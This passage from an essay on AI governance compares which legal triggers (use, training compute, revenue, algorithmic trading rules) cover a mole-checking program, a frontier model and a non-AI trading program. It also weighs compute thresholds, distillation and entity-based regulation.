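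The second is a frontier model that a company with revenue of $5 billion trains with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and sells as a general assistant. It exceeds the thresholds in Europe and in all three states. Medical device law doesn't apply, because the company doesn't sell the model for diagnosis. A doctor can still show it a photograph of a mole. The patient then faces much the same danger as with the small program, but nobody has had to show that the model is good at the task.

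The third is a trading program without any AI. It buys a share when its average price over the past 50 days rises above its average over the past 200, and sells when it falls below. The AI Act's preamble excludes systems like this because a programmer wrote every rule. But the EU's rules on algorithmic trading require firms to test such programs, limit their orders and be able to cancel all of those orders at once.

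| Rule | Trigger | Mole program | Frontier model | Trading program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | AI in a listed use or product | Yes | Only in such a use | No |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | General-purpose model, presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP | No | Yes | No |
| California, New York and Illinois | Foundation model above 10²⁶ FLOP, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | No | Yes | No |
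| EU medical device law | Medical purpose | Yes | Only if sold for one | No |
| EU trading rules | Orders placed by an algorithm | No | Only if it trades | Yes |
| Negligence law | Careless harm | After harm | After harm | After harm |

No rule in the table applies to all three systems before they do harm, and no rule applies to a system simply because it is AI. But whether a system counts as AI does affect whether the high-risk rules cover it. The Act covers a bank that judges borrowers with a learned model, but may not cover one that uses a points system written by its staff, even if both turn away the same people. Bennett Moses warned about this kind of boundary.

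The trading rules avoid this problem because they apply whether a person wrote the program's logic or a machine learned it. This makes sense because trading software can cause large losses without any AI. In August 2012, for example, a faulty software update at Knight Capital, an American broker, sent out millions of unintended orders, and the firm lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes.

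### What each trigger stands for

Each trigger is a proxy, an easy check that stands in for a harder one. How a product is used stands in for how much damage a mistake would do. This works well for the mole program but poorly for a model with thousands of uses, and it misses harm that occurs before anyone uses the product, as in the attack on Hugging Face. *AI is Like…*, a review of 55 analogies for AI, similarly criticizes treating AI as an ordinary product, because product safety rules can miss risks during development.

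Compute stands in for capability, which in turn stands in for danger. Its great advantage is that a company can work it out before training begins, whereas nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it exists. The disadvantage is that developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. If efficiency grows by a factor of *g* each year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁶ ÷ *g*ᵗ after *t* years. Three of the estimates of efficiency that Cunningham and colleagues compared give these results:

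| Yearly growth in efficiency | Compute needed after 2 years | Time until a tenth is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 years |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 years |
| 10 times | 10²⁴ | 1 year |

On the middle estimate, a model as capable as one at California's compute threshold today could need an amount of compute close to Europe's lower threshold in two years, and less than that soon afterwards. The compute needed may fall more slowly than this for small developers, since some of the new methods help only in very large models.

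A developer can also train a small model on the answers of a large one, which is known as distillation. California's definition counts the compute used for a model's original training and for later changes to it, but doesn't mention the compute used to train a separate teacher model. JD Supra reports that New York's first version covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in computing power. The definition that replaced it depends on the 10²⁶ figure, like California's.

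A fixed threshold can also cover too much. As chips get cheaper, more companies will train models above 10²⁶ operations, including models well behind the best. Raising the threshold would exempt those models, but it would also exempt more models with capabilities that worry people today. Whether to raise or lower it depends on the danger it is meant to address. If the danger comes from capabilities nobody has seen before, the threshold should rise with the computation used to train the most advanced models. If it comes from a particular ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, the threshold should fall as models need less computation to gain that ability.

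California has mostly chosen to keep its law aimed at the most advanced models. From January 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions so that they still describe those models. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them and whether outsiders can check. But the department can only make recommendations, so an outdated threshold stays in force until the legislature changes it. The legislature also acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in future and may need another law.

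### Regulating the company instead

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed a different trigger in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They would regulate the company that develops the most advanced AI instead of each model above a threshold, much as banking law regulates banks rather than individual loans. The trigger could be very high yearly spending on AI research and development. They argue that many risks depend on how a company behaves as a whole, including how it protects its models from theft and uses them internally. Training compute is also becoming a worse guide to capability, because some models do better when they use more computing power to answer a question.

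A spending trigger would adjust to progress better than a fixed amount of compute, as long as the most advanced research remains expensive. It would also spare most start-ups, which partly answers Dickinson's worry about rules that protect large companies from small ones. His worry about capture remains, because a company's own practices can still become law. California's legislature, perhaps sensibly, made safety plans compulsory after noting that the major developers had already adopted them voluntarily.

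The $500 million revenue test in the three states is a cruder version of the same idea. Revenue shows whether a company can afford to comply, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous its models are. A start-up could raise $2 billion from investors, train a model above the threshold and have only the lighter duties because it had sold very little. A test based on spending would cover that start-up. A developer could not avoid the revenue test by splitting into smaller companies, because the law adds up the revenue of all its affiliates.

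Neither kind of company test would cover a small group that cheaply copies what a large laboratory could do two years earlier. The states' laws also leave out people who only use someone else's model, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out for New York. Controlling who can order DNA would still work against both groups if the danger is a new disease. Harms that need only software, such as a cyberattack, involve no similar material that governments could control. For those harms, governments would have about two years, on the middle estimate of efficiency gains, between the first model that can do the damage and one that needs a tenth of the compute to train.
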